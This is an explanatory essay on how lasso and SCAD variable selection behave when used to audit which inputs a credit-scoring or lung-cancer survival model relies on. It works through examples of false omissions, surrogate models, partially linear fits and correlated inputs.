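# Sparse Variable Selection as a Basis for Auditing Which Inputs a Model Relies On

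## Sparse selection and the question an input audit asks

Sparse variable selection is the statistical practice of cutting a long list of candidate inputs down to the few a model needs to predict well. The best-known method is the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Statisticians use it when there are hundreds or thousands of candidates, such as genes, entries in a credit file or measurements from a medical scan. The inputs with nonzero coefficients form the selected set. Because that set is short enough to read, people often treat it as an account of what a model relies on. An input audit needs such an account because it examines which inputs a model's outputs depend on, and how strongly.

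Suppose a reviewer has to approve a bank's credit-scoring model. The bank holds about 4,000 pieces of information on each applicant, and its data team gives the reviewer a list of ten, each with a coefficient. The list includes income, months since the last missed payment and the share of existing credit in use, but not race, sex or religion. The reviewer must say whether the model uses a forbidden input. A reviewer at a hospital would worry instead about a hazardous input, such as a code for the scanner that took an image, which may predict illness only because sicker patients go to one site.

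In the United States the credit reviewer's question has a fairly exact legal form. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor "shall not take a prohibited basis into account" when it scores or otherwise evaluates applicants. The provision has no accuracy threshold, so on its face a lender breaks it by letting race move a score even slightly. Bank examiners work from nearly the same wording in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's guidance, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*. For some inputs, the direction of the effect also matters. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, for example, provided that applicants aged 62 or older do at least as well on it as younger ones. Some of the distinctions are very fine. A creditor may consider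 whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home, but not whether there is a telephone listing in the applicant's name.

The question has become more important this year. A revision of Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026 according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), removed liability for neutral policies that merely produce unequal results. A neutral criterion that stands in for a protected trait now creates liability only if the lender designed or applied it with that intention. *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA*, in National Mortgage Professional, describes a shift of legal risk from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document decisions. Two civil-rights and community-development groups are contesting the revision in court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued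 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), an October 29 announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent them. While the revision stands, a federal examiner has less use for comparisons of approval rates and more use for a reliable list of a model's inputs.

### The lasso and its threshold

Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, identified two problems with ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear model. Its predictions often vary too much from sample to sample, and with many inputs it produces too many coefficients to interpret easily. The existing remedies had drawbacks. Subset selection keeps some inputs and discards the rest, but a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression is more stable because it shrinks all the coefficients smoothly, but it sets none of them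 to zero.

The lasso shrinks and selects at once. For n cases with outcomes yᵢ and inputs xᵢⱼ, all centred on zero, it chooses the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first term is the squared error. The second is the penalty, and the penalty level λ sets how strongly it pushes coefficients to zero.

When the inputs are uncorrelated, a little algebra shows where the cut falls. Divide each input by its standard deviation sⱼ, so that all of them vary by the same amount, and let the penalty apply to the coefficients on these rescaled inputs, γⱼ = sⱼβⱼ. Write cⱼ for the value of γⱼ that least squares would choose without a penalty. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared error splits into a separate piece for each one, and the lasso can treat every input on its own by minimising

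½(γⱼ − cⱼ)² + λ|γⱼ|

Take the case where cⱼ is positive. For positive γⱼ the slope of this expression is γⱼ − cⱼ + λ, which reaches zero at γⱼ = cⱼ − λ. That solution is positive only if cⱼ is larger than λ. If it is not, the expression rises as soon as γⱼ moves away from zero in either direction, and the minimum sits at exactly zero. Negative values work the same way in mirror image. Since cⱼ is just the ordinary least-squares coefficient bⱼ times the standard deviation, the lasso keeps an input only if

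|bⱼ| × sⱼ > λ

and it pulls the rescaled coefficients of the survivors towards zero by λ. (Ridge regression squares the coefficients in its penalty. The slope of a square is zero at zero, so nothing holds a coefficient there.)

Suppose one input has a coefficient of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives 0.5 and 1, so at λ = 0.6 the lasso drops the first input, despite its larger coefficient, and keeps the second. This is easy to miss because glmnet, a standard lasso package, rescales the inputs by default before fitting and then returns the coefficients in their original units, so its output does not show the products that decided the selection. If the analyst switches the rescaling off, the condition for keeping an input becomes |bⱼ| × sⱼ² > λ, and the selected set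 can then depend on whether a length is recorded in feet or metres.

The square of the product, (bⱼsⱼ)², is the increase in mean squared error from removing an uncorrelated input from the least-squares fit. When inputs are uncorrelated, the lasso therefore discards exactly those whose removal would raise the mean squared error by λ² or less. When inputs are correlated, selection depends on how much each input adds to the accuracy provided by the others. In both cases, selection depends only on average accuracy, regardless of what an input measures or whether a law forbids its use.

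Tibshirani illustrated the lasso with data from men about to have their prostates removed. The task was to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood, from eight clinical measures. With a penalty chosen for predictive accuracy, the lasso kept cancer volume, prostate weight and seminal vesicle invasion, and set the coefficients of the other five measures, including age, to zero. Tibshirani then refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90 percent of the refitted coefficients excluded zero only for cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion, so the selection of prostate weight was less certain.

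### Models with a linear part and a flexible part

Plenty of models are linear in some inputs and not in others. A partially linear model has the form

Y = Xβ + g(Z) + noise

Here X contains the inputs of the linear part, often thousands, each with its own coefficient in β. Z contains a few other inputs, and g, the flexible part, is an unspecified function of them that the analyst fits with splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces) or a neural network. Engle, Granger, Rice and Weiss introduced the model in 1986 to study how electricity sales vary with the weather, according to *Consistent covariate selection and post model selection inference in semiparametric regression*. Müller and van de Geer (2013), in *The partial linear model in high dimensions*, give a hypothetical farming example in which Y is the yield of genetically modified plants, X is the activity of their genes,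 and Z is water and temperature. Both too little and too much water reduce the yield, so a single coefficient can't express water's effect.

Analysts who want a short list put the lasso penalty on β alone. The reasons are clearest in Xie and Huang's *SCAD-Penalized Regression in High-Dimensional Partially Linear Models* (2009), which uses a close relative of the lasso that leaves large coefficients unshrunk. In their motivating biomedical example, probably only a few of the thousands of gene measurements matter, so it makes sense to select among them. The clinical or environmental covariates are included because omitting them would bias the estimated gene effects, and their inclusion is not in question. Xie and Huang therefore place no penalty on the flexible part. Müller and van de Geer do penalize it, but to keep g smooth, and a common choice of penalty is the total squared curvature of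 g. Selection is also harder to apply to a curve in practice, because a curve has no single coefficient for a penalty to set to zero.

The selected set covers only the inputs in X. If the bank had put the applicant's age or postcode into Z, that input could strongly affect the score through g without appearing among the ten selected inputs, because selection was never applied to it. The auditor therefore has to ask for the inputs to g as well, and needs another method to measure their influence. The linear coefficients also depend on how well the analyst has fitted g, which is a separate statistical problem.

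### Three uses of selection

The bank's page of ten inputs could have come out of quite different procedures, and it would look the same in each case.

If the bank deployed the lasso fit itself, the ten coefficients are the linear part of the model. A zero coefficient then means that changing that input in an applicant's file, with everything else held fixed, does not change the linear part's result. The reviewer can confirm this by reading the formula. A zero coefficient on race does not establish that the whole model ignores race, which could still affect the score through the flexible part, through an input computed from race earlier in the pipeline, or through a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about race because the two are correlated.

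Alternatively, the bank may run a more complicated model, such as a neural network, and the data team may have fitted a lasso to the network's outputs. The lasso is then a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one, and its zero coefficients describe the surrogate rather than the network. The threshold rule shows how this can go wrong even under favorable conditions. Suppose the deployed model is linear, with uncorrelated inputs and scores that have a variance of 1, and it subtracts 0.08 from the score of every applicant with a certain forbidden characteristic, which half the applicants have. An input that is on for half the cases has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the product of its coefficient and standard deviation has a magnitude of 0.04, and a surrogate with λ = 0.05 drops it. Leaving the input out adds only 0.0016 to the surrogate's squared error, less than 0.2 percent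 of the variance in the scores, so a check on how closely the surrogate tracks the model would hardly detect the omission, even though the model marks down half the applicants.

Selection can also serve as a filter before the audit. A data scientist runs the lasso on past repayment records to narrow the 4,000 candidate inputs to ten, and the auditor then examines how the deployed model uses those ten. The lasso is fitted to the repayment records without using the deployed model, so a zero coefficient means that the input added little to the prediction of repayment in those records. The deployed model may still rely heavily on that input, since another team may have trained it with other data or another method.

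How far an auditor can correct for this depends on their access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a method for settings where nobody can submit new cases to the model. The method scores inputs using only the data and the model's predictions, and the paper acknowledges that such scores can only reflect the data. A surrogate fitted to a log of past decisions has the same limitation. If two inputs rose and fell together throughout the log, an auditor cannot tell from it which of them the model uses. An auditor who can submit altered applications can change one of the two inputs and see whether the model's score changes.

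### Prediction, computation and cause

People use a selected set of inputs to answer three questions: which inputs predict the outcome in the data, which ones the model uses, and which ones cause the outcome in the world. The rule about telephones shows that the first two can have different answers. In records where nearly everyone with a home telephone also had a listing, the two inputs would predict repayment about equally well. The law allows a model to use the telephone but not the listing, and no amount of repayment data can establish which one a given model uses. High accuracy does not establish it either, because a model can label every case in a dataset correctly without having learned the process that produced the labels (*AttributionLab*, 2023).

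Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two ways of computing Shapley values, which divide the credit for a single prediction among the inputs. The interventional method breaks the correlations between inputs. In a linear model, each input then gets its coefficient times its difference from the average, so an input that the model does not use gets zero. The observational method keeps the correlations, so an unused input can earn credit because it carries information about the used ones. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. Only the observational method gave body mass index nonzero credit.

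Chen and colleagues see a use for the observational answer, which could reveal that a model depends on an excluded sensitive trait through its correlates. But for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, they recommend the interventional answer, which is true to the model. They tested this advice on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by one kind of credit or the other, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster. Some of the changes made under the observational ranking were to inputs that the model barely used.

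The observational ranking did better at finding causes in a simulation by Chen and colleagues. They took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from those 40. The lasso they fitted to the result tended to select only a few of the correlated genes. The interventional ranking described this lasso more exactly but recovered fewer of the 40 genes than the observational ranking did. This is only modest evidence about real causes, because the simulation guaranteed that every cause was among the measured genes. In ordinary records, an unmeasured cause can make any input that moves with it look important, and ruling that out requires an experiment or assumptions from outside the data.

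Under the credit rule, an input audit concerns which inputs the model computes with. An explanation is called faithful if it matches what the output depends on, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says researchers have measured this property in several ways that are not equivalent. Tibshirani's prostate equation faithfully shows that age has no influence on its predictions, but age's zero coefficient is poor evidence about whether antigen levels vary with age in men. A filter gets misread in the opposite direction, when the reviewer takes a result about repayment records to be about the bank's model.

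### Dangerous inputs and false omissions

An input is dangerous for an audit if the model's use of it would change the verdict, however little it adds to average accuracy. The same input can be dangerous in one audit and harmless in another. In a credit review, race is dangerous, and age is dangerous when it counts against older applicants but acceptable when it favours them. A scanner code is dangerous if the hospital plans to use the model at a new site. Whether an input is dangerous has nothing to do with the quantity that the lasso compares with λ. Selection will probably find a dangerous input that contributes a lot to accuracy, but it may miss one that contributes little.

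When a selected set is used to represent a model, it can leave out an input the model relies on (a false omission) or include one the model does not rely on (a false inclusion). Both errors can occur with a surrogate or a filter. Neither can occur within the linear part when the bank has deployed the lasso fit itself, because the set then contains exactly the inputs that the linear part uses.

For an auditor, a false omission is much worse than a false inclusion, mainly because nobody is likely to catch it. When an input is falsely included, the reviewer can change it in some test applications and find that the scores stay the same, which takes an afternoon. When an input is falsely omitted, nothing prompts the reviewer to test it. The reviewer wrongly reports that the model does not use the input, and the bank and its applicants continue to rely on that report.

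False inclusions also cause problems. A list of 400 inputs is too long to be of much use, and a bank accused on the basis of a surrogate's coefficient can fairly object if its model never used the input. But an auditor who can query the model can check each disputed input, so a longer list, which a lower λ produces, is usually better. Analysts commonly choose λ by cross-validation, which fits the surrogate on part of the data and keeps the value that gives the best predictions on the rest. This procedure gives no extra weight to omissions, so the λ it selects may be far too high for an audit.

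Mathematical guarantees do not remove the risk of omitting a relevant input. Xie and Huang prove that, under their conditions and with enough data, their method almost certainly separates inputs with nonzero coefficients from those with zero coefficients. One condition is that the nonzero coefficients all stay above some fixed size as the data grow. In any actual sample, a nonzero coefficient can still be too small for the method to keep.

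## A lung cancer model that selects scan features

The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled more than 53,000 people between August 2002 and April 2004 and randomly assigned about half of them to screening by computed tomography (CT). Lung cancer mortality was 20 percent lower in that group. In *Penalized Deep Partially Linear Cox Models with Application to CT Scans*, Sun, Haridas and colleagues (2023) used scans from 368 participants diagnosed with lung cancer to study which properties of a tumour's image predict how long the patient lives. Software measured 320 texture features in each scan, such as how much the brightness varies from point to point. The model has a linear part, which applies a selection penalty to these features, and a flexible part, a small neural network that takes in age, sex, race, body mass index, smoking history and cancer stage without selecting among them.

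This split suits a search for new predictors, but it means that selection never touches the inputs a fairness reviewer would ask about first.

### The hazard formula

Of the 368 patients, 272 were still alive when follow-up ended, so nobody knows their full survival times. Survival analysis gets round this by modelling the hazard, which is the rate of death at time t among patients who have lived until then. In the model of Sun and colleagues it is

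h(t | X, Z) = h₀(t) × exp(Xβ + g(Z))

X contains the texture features and Z the clinical facts. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is common to all patients and can take any shape over time. Xβ + g(Z) is the patient's risk score. The score is exponentiated, so raising texture feature j by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(βⱼ), whatever the patient's age or race. With a coefficient of 0.07, each one-unit increase raises the hazard by about 7 percent. When g is linear, this is the Cox model, the usual hazard model in medical research.

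The model can be fitted without h₀. For each death, the model gives the probability that this patient would be the one to die, out of everyone still under observation. That probability is the patient's exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over everyone under observation at the time, and h₀(t) cancels because it multiplies every term. If three patients are under observation with exp(score) values of 2, 1 and 1, and the first one dies, the probability is one half. Fitting the model means finding the β and g that make the product of these probabilities over all the deaths, called the partial likelihood, high. Survivors enter the calculation only as patients who were under observation when someone else died, so most of the information comes from the 96 deaths.

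### SCAD and the lasso

The penalty on β is SCAD, short for smoothly clipped absolute deviation, which Fan and Li proposed in 2001. The lasso's penalty has the same slope, λ, at every size of coefficient, which is why it pulls even the largest ones towards zero by λ. SCAD's slope depends on the size of the coefficient:

- λ, when |β| is at most λ
- (aλ − |β|) / (a − 1), when |β| lies between λ and aλ
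- 0, when |β| is larger than aλ

The usual value of a is 3.7. For uncorrelated inputs with a standard deviation of 1, a squared-error fit with λ = 0.3 gives these results:

| Coefficient without a penalty | With the lasso | With SCAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

Both penalties set coefficients to zero below the same threshold, so at a given λ SCAD is no less likely than the lasso to drop a relevant input. An analyst who tunes the lasso for prediction has to keep λ low, because a high value shrinks large coefficients too much, but a low value lets irrelevant inputs in. SCAD shrinks large coefficients less, so it can use a higher λ. In simulations by Xie and Huang with 100 cases and ten uncorrelated linear inputs, six of them irrelevant, SCAD removed about 4.5 of the six on average and the lasso only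 about 2.4. An auditor who worries more about missing relevant inputs than about including irrelevant ones may still prefer the lasso.

The real inputs in that simulation had coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and even the smallest was about ten times its standard error. No sensible method would miss them, so the simulation provides little evidence about weak inputs.

### Fitting the two parts in turn

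Sun and colleagues fit the network and the coefficients alternately:

1. Start from an initial guess for β.
2. Hold β fixed and improve the network with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. A few steps are enough in their experience, and too many can make the network overfit.
3. Hold the network fixed and update β. A quadratic approximation turns the partial likelihood into a weighted least-squares problem. The program then takes the texture features one at a time, finds what each adds given all the others, and applies SCAD's rule, which sets most coefficients to zero.
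4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimates settle.

Each part therefore fits whatever the other leaves unexplained.

In the simulations, they chose the λ with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which is minus twice the log partial likelihood plus log n for every selected feature, where n is the number of patients. With 500 patients, log n is about 6.2, so adding a feature lowers the criterion only if it raises the log partial likelihood by more than about 3.1.

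### Omissions in the simulations

Sun and colleagues simulated data with eight clinical inputs and either 600 or 1,200 texture features, of which ten had nonzero coefficients. Each dataset had 500 or 1,500 patients, and they generated 500 datasets for each combination. They measured accuracy with the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5.

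When the clinical inputs had curved and interacting effects, the model's median C-index was between 0.83 and 0.87, higher than that of any of the five models it was compared with. When the effects were linear, a network was unnecessary, and the model reached only 0.83 to 0.89, compared with about 0.92 for simpler Cox models.

Selection errors matter more for an audit. The table gives averages for the curved case, which has ten real features to find. Cox boosting, one of the competing methods, builds a model by adding small contributions from one feature at a time.

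| Patients | Texture features | False inclusions, penalised network model | False omissions, penalised network model | False inclusions, Cox boosting | False omissions, Cox boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 600 | 2.52 | 1.48 | 26.02 | 1.29 |
| 500 | 1,200 | 2.88 | 2.14 | 26.59 | 1.69 |
| 1,500 | 600 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 24.02 | 0.90 |
| 1,500 | 1,200 | 0.94 | 1.74 | 24.56 | 1.36 |

Tripling the number of patients nearly eliminated the false inclusions with 600 candidates, but it reduced the false omissions only from 1.48 to 1.12. An auditor would prefer the larger reduction to be in false omissions. The boosting columns also complicate the advice to prefer a longer list, because including about 24 more wrong entries recovered less than half a real feature on average.

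The linear case had the worst result. With 500 patients and 600 candidates, the penalised network model selected about seven features, and nearly all of them were real, but it missed 3.5 of the ten. An ordinary Cox model with the SCAD penalty missed 1.3. A reviewer who checked every entry on the list would find almost nothing wrong with it. (With 1,200 candidates the task should be harder, yet omissions fell to 1.8, so tuning or the particular coefficients probably played a part.)

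### Five texture features

For the real patients, Sun and colleagues split the data at random 100 times, training on 80 percent and testing on the rest. Their model's median C-index was 0.708, compared with 0.672 for the next best model, a survival model made entirely of a neural network, and 0.655 for the SCAD-penalised Cox model. Each test set held only about 19 deaths, so a single split is weak evidence of which model is better.

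The reported selection has five features: "large dependence low gray level emphasis", which appeared in 71 of the 100 fits, cluster shade (57), "large area low gray level emphasis" (51), contrast (41) and "large area emphasis". The two low-gray-level features reflect soft tissue and may indicate that the tumour has invaded lymphatic or blood vessels. The other three describe how rough and uneven the tumour looks. The average hazard ratios are small: 1.09 for cluster shade, 1.07 for the most frequently selected feature and 1.02 for contrast.

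The five features come from counting selections across 100 fits, and there may be no single fit that selected exactly these five. Fifty-nine of the fits left out contrast. Any two training sets shared about 80 percent of their patients, so results would probably be less stable with new patients than these counts suggest. A hospital that deployed one of the fits would have to show its reviewer the features that particular fit selected.

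Texture features are sensitive to how the software outlines the tumour and, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, to the type of scanner. The team standardised the brightness of the images before measuring texture, which should help, but a selected feature might still be partly a proxy for the scanner. The hospital reviewer couldn't tell this from the feature's name, but could check by comparing its values across scanners.

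### What selection consistency promises

Sun and colleagues prove that, as the number of patients grows, the probability of estimating the coefficient as exactly zero for every texture feature whose true coefficient is zero approaches one. They call this selection consistency. As stated, it rules out only false inclusions. Their other theorem protects against false omissions by showing that the estimates converge on the true coefficients. A feature with a fixed nonzero coefficient therefore stays in the selected set once there are enough patients, but a weak feature may require a great many patients.

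The theorem's assumptions imply a minimum size for the real coefficients. As the data grow, λ must shrink more slowly than the estimation error, and the penalty's slope at every real coefficient must be no larger, in order of magnitude, than that error. For coefficients below λ, SCAD's slope equals λ, which is too large. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if any real coefficient stays below λ, and in effect it needs all of them to be at least about 3.7λ. The simulations drew the ten real coefficients from a uniform distribution, so some may have been too small, which would help explain why omissions persisted with 1,500 patients.

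Xie and Huang state their minimum-signal condition explicitly. So do Cheng, Zhang and Shang (2013) in *Sparse and Efficient Estimation for Partial Spline Models with Increasing Dimension*, which uses a lasso that penalises a coefficient less when an initial estimate of it is large. These older theorems also specify how fast the number of inputs can grow. Xie and Huang require it to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of cases, and Cheng and colleagues more slowly than the cube root. Growth rates don't set a limit for a single dataset, but the trial is far from the situation they describe. It had 320 texture features and about 294 patients in a training set, and the square root of 294 is about 17. The convergence rate that Sun and colleagues prove has no term for the number of features, so it is most naturally read as a result about a fixed number of features and a growing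 number of patients.

Some of the conditions are open to inspection:

- **Number of inputs.** An auditor can count the inputs and the cases.
- **Overlap between the parts.** No combination of linear inputs may be a function of the flexible inputs. An auditor can test one input at a time by predicting it from the flexible ones. Testing all combinations is impossible with 320 features and 294 patients, because some combination will then look perfectly predictable by chance. The condition is still standard: *Estimation and inference of high-dimensional partially linear regression models with latent factors* (2025) assumes a version of it.
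- **Follow-up.** Every kind of patient must have some chance of dying during the study and some chance of outliving it. All three patients with stage IV cancer died, which is too few to tell whether the second half holds for them.
- **Continuous inputs.** The proof assumes that the inputs jointly have a probability density. Race, sex and stage are categories and have none. This may be a convenience of the proof, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover the trial.

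An auditor most needs to check the minimum signal condition but can't, because that would require knowing the true sizes of the coefficients that the method has set to zero. The proof also shows only that a good solution exists among the local optima, the points that no small change improves. Refitting from several starting guesses would show whether the program keeps reaching the same solution.

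### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer theory concerns inputs that the analyst names in advance. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Regression Models with Interval-Censored Failure Time Data*, study diseases whose onset is known only to fall between two examinations. They establish the large-sample behaviour of the coefficients in the linear part of the model and show that the network converges at the best possible rate, but their method does not select inputs. Okuno, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased machine learning for partially linear accelerated failure time models*, use a model in which an input stretches or shortens survival time. They obtain valid inference for a chosen exposure while using flexible machine learning to adjust for the other inputs.

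For an auditor who already suspects a particular input, an interval around its coefficient is more useful than selection consistency. The interval can show that the data are too limited to rule out a harmful effect, where selection would only return a coefficient of zero. The debiased lasso gives a similar interval when there are many inputs. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) explains that this method corrects the lasso's shrinkage and estimates an input's coefficient in the full model, whether or not the lasso selected that input. The correction requires an extra set of regressions. Sun and colleagues say that measuring the uncertainty of their estimates remains a significant challenge.

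*FLEXI-Haz* (2025) criticizes the hazard formula itself. A partially linear Cox model assumes that every input to the network has a proportional effect that stays the same over time, which is much stronger than assuming this only for the few linear inputs of interest. The assumption would fail if, for example, cancer stage mattered more in the first year than in the fifth.

A few outliers can distort which inputs a model selects. They are hard to find because the analyst looks for them in the errors of a model they have already distorted, and *Robust Variable Selection in High-dimensional Nonparametric Additive Model* (2025) notes that this masking is worse in nonlinear models. Martínez (2025), in *A robust estimation and variable selection approach*, caps the influence of any single case. The method also penalises the overall size of each curve in the flexible part of the model, so a whole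 curve can drop to zero and its input can be left off the list, just as a linear input can. The evidence comes from simulations and a dataset on beta-carotene in blood. A cap on influence could also discount a small group of patients whose outcomes really differ.

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general selection guarantee. Its method provably recovers exactly the right inputs for a broad class of smooth functions, without knowing the function's form. The required number of cases grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 320 inputs would require some unknown multiple of 102,400 cases. A preliminary screening step greatly reduces this requirement, but it ranks inputs by how much the output curves as they change. An input with a straight-line effect has no curvature, so the screening can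 discard it however steep the line is. In the lung cancer model, it could discard the very inputs that Sun and colleagues wanted to find. Du and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend a different screening method for linear models.

### Where race went

Race is an input to the network, so the list of five texture features doesn't show whether the model relies on race. Even if the network raised the predicted hazard of every Black patient by half, the list could still contain the same five features.

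The published curves show how the network's output changes with age, body mass index and years of smoking, separately for men and women. Sun and colleagues held the other categorical inputs at their most common values, which for race is white, so the curves don't show how the output changes with race. Of the 368 patients, 339 were white, 14 were Black and 8 were Asian. Three of the Black patients died.

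An auditor with access to the network could quickly measure how race affects a prediction by changing the race in a patient's record, leaving everything else alone, and taking the ratio of the two predicted hazards. The baseline and the texture features cancel, which leaves exp(g(Z′) − g(Z)), where Z′ is the altered record. With only 14 Black patients, the ratio may vary considerably between training runs, so the auditor should test the fit that the hospital deploys.

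*Neural Network-Based Partial-Linear Single-Index Models for Environmental Mixtures Analysis* (Do, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places race differently. Its model of blood fats in 800 American adults passes eight chemical exposures through a neural network and puts age, sex and race in an unpenalised linear part. The paper can therefore report race coefficients with intervals, such as −0.203 (−0.319 to −0.059) for non-Hispanic Black adults relative to non-Hispanic white adults. These coefficients still depend on how the flexible part is modelled. For the category "other race", an earlier version with splines gave 0.409 and an interval that excluded zero, while the network version gave 0.003 and an interval that included it.

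Xie and Huang modelled the wages of 534 workers, with years of experience as the flexible input and race among the 14 inputs in the penalised linear part. SCAD dropped the indicator for Hispanic workers. Without a penalty, its coefficient was −0.588 with a standard error of 0.868, so the data were compatible with anything from a small advantage to a gap larger than the one they estimated between men and women. The zero reflects the imprecision of the estimate, but someone who saw only the selected set might take it as a finding that Hispanic workers earned the same as others.

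Race was available to the model in all three studies. In one its effect was not visible, and in another it had a coefficient. In the third, selection removed some of the race indicators but kept the one for Black workers. An auditor therefore needs to know both which inputs entered the flexible part of the model and which linear inputs were penalized.

### What the flexible part leaves over

The linear part has a blind spot of its own. Robinson's method of 1988, which Xie and Huang build on, shows where it comes from. Predict the outcome from the flexible inputs and keep the errors. Predict each linear input from the flexible inputs and keep those errors too. Then regress the first set of errors on the second:

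Y − E[Y | Z] = (X − E[X | Z])β + noise

Here E[Y | Z] is the average outcome for cases with flexible inputs Z. Subtracting it removes the curve g, because Z completely determines g. This step, called partialling out, lets the analyst estimate β without bias from g, but the linear part then uses only the variation in X that Z cannot predict.

Suppose a hospital's risk score rises by 1 for each unit of a texture feature whose standard deviation is 1. A reviewer fits a partially linear surrogate to the scores, with λ = 0.3. The surrogate keeps the feature only if its coefficient, multiplied by the standard deviation that the flexible inputs leave unexplained, exceeds λ. If the flexible inputs, such as age, smoking and hospital site, carry no information about the feature, the product is 1 and the surrogate keeps it. If they explain 96 percent of the feature's variance, the remaining variance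 is 0.04 and the remaining standard deviation is its square root, 0.2. The product is then also 0.2, so the surrogate drops the feature. At this λ, the surrogate drops any input with a coefficient and standard deviation of 1 once the flexible inputs explain at least 91 percent of its variance.

Omitting the texture feature raises the surrogate's mean squared error by only 0.04, because its flexible part accounts for the predictable 96 percent of the feature. But raising the feature by one unit, with everything else fixed, still adds a full point to the hospital model's score. This is therefore a false omission of a strong input. It could cause harm at a new hospital, where different scanners may break the link between the feature and the clinical facts. The model's scores would then shift because of a feature that isn't on the reviewer's list.

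The figure of 0.2 assumes a favourable choice of scale. Xie and Huang rescale the leftover part of each input to a standard deviation of 1 before they apply the penalty, so that inputs with little variation "will not be discriminated against". Without rescaling, the coefficient times the leftover variance has to exceed λ for the feature to be kept, and here that product is only 0.04. The alternating fit of Sun and colleagues doesn't rescale, and a squared-error lasso that worked the same way would drop the feature at any λ of 0.04 or more. With SCAD, whose penalty levels off, the result at low λ can also depend on the starting guess.

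A table of correlations won't reliably reveal the problem. For example, a linear input equal to the squared difference between a patient's age and the average age may have almost no correlation with age, even though age determines it completely. The auditor should predict each linear input from the flexible ones, using a method that can fit curves, and measure how much variation is left unexplained.

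Some software does the opposite and assigns the shared variation to the linear part of the model. *deepregression* (2021) gives a toy example with 1,000 cases in which the outcome is 2x plus noise, and x enters both the linear part and a network. The network could absorb any share of the slope, so the linear coefficient could be almost anything. The package removes any linear function of x from the network's output, and the coefficient returns to about 2. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) gives the general condition: the linear part is identified if no different linear predictor yields the same loss. Under this convention, the texture feature in the hospital example would be much less likely to disappear. But its coefficient would also include effects of age and smoking that correlate with it, and could be well above or below 1.

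## Correlated inputs and credit models

A plain lasso, with no flexible part, can also drop a strong input because of correlation. Its penalty depends on the size of the coefficients, so using one input that carries a little of several others can incur a smaller penalty than using those inputs themselves. Credit files contain many such combinations, including bureau scores, which condense dozens of entries, and debt-to-income ratios, which combine two.

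### An irrelevant input that enters first

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give the simplest case. It has three inputs, but only two of them affect the outcome:

y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + noise

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

Here x₁, x₂ and e are uncorrelated, and every input has a variance of 1. The third input has no effect on y, but its correlation with each of the others is 2/3.

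Zhao and Yu ran the lasso on 1,000 simulated cases. Without the noise, a little algebra gives the whole sequence of solutions. At any solution, the covariance between each selected input and the error (y minus the lasso's prediction) has an absolute value of exactly λ. For each unselected input, the absolute value is at most λ.

Start with λ so high that nothing is selected. The error is then y itself, and its covariance is 2 with x₁, 3 with x₂ and (2/3)×2 + (2/3)×3 = 3.33 with x₃. As λ falls, the irrelevant x₃ therefore enters first, at 3.33. Its coefficient grows as 3.33 − λ, and each unit of it takes 2/3 off the covariances of the other two. For x₂ this leaves 3 − (2/3)(3.33 − λ), which equals λ at 2.33, so x₂ enters there. From then on, holding both covariances at λ gives

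β₂ = 1.4 − 0.6λ and β₃ = 2.4 − 0.6λ

The covariance of x₁ with the residual is now 2 − (2/3)β₃ = 0.4 + 0.4λ, which equals λ when λ falls to 0.67. Below that, the coefficients β₁, β₂ and β₃ are 2 − 3λ, 3 − 3λ and 3λ.

| λ | x₁ (true value 2) | x₂ (true value 3) | x₃ (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

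For λ between 0.67 and 2.33, the lasso selects x₂ and x₃ and omits x₁, whose true coefficient is 2. If x₃ were not a candidate, the lasso would keep x₁ at any λ below 2. No value of λ gives the right set, because x₃ stays in until λ reaches zero.

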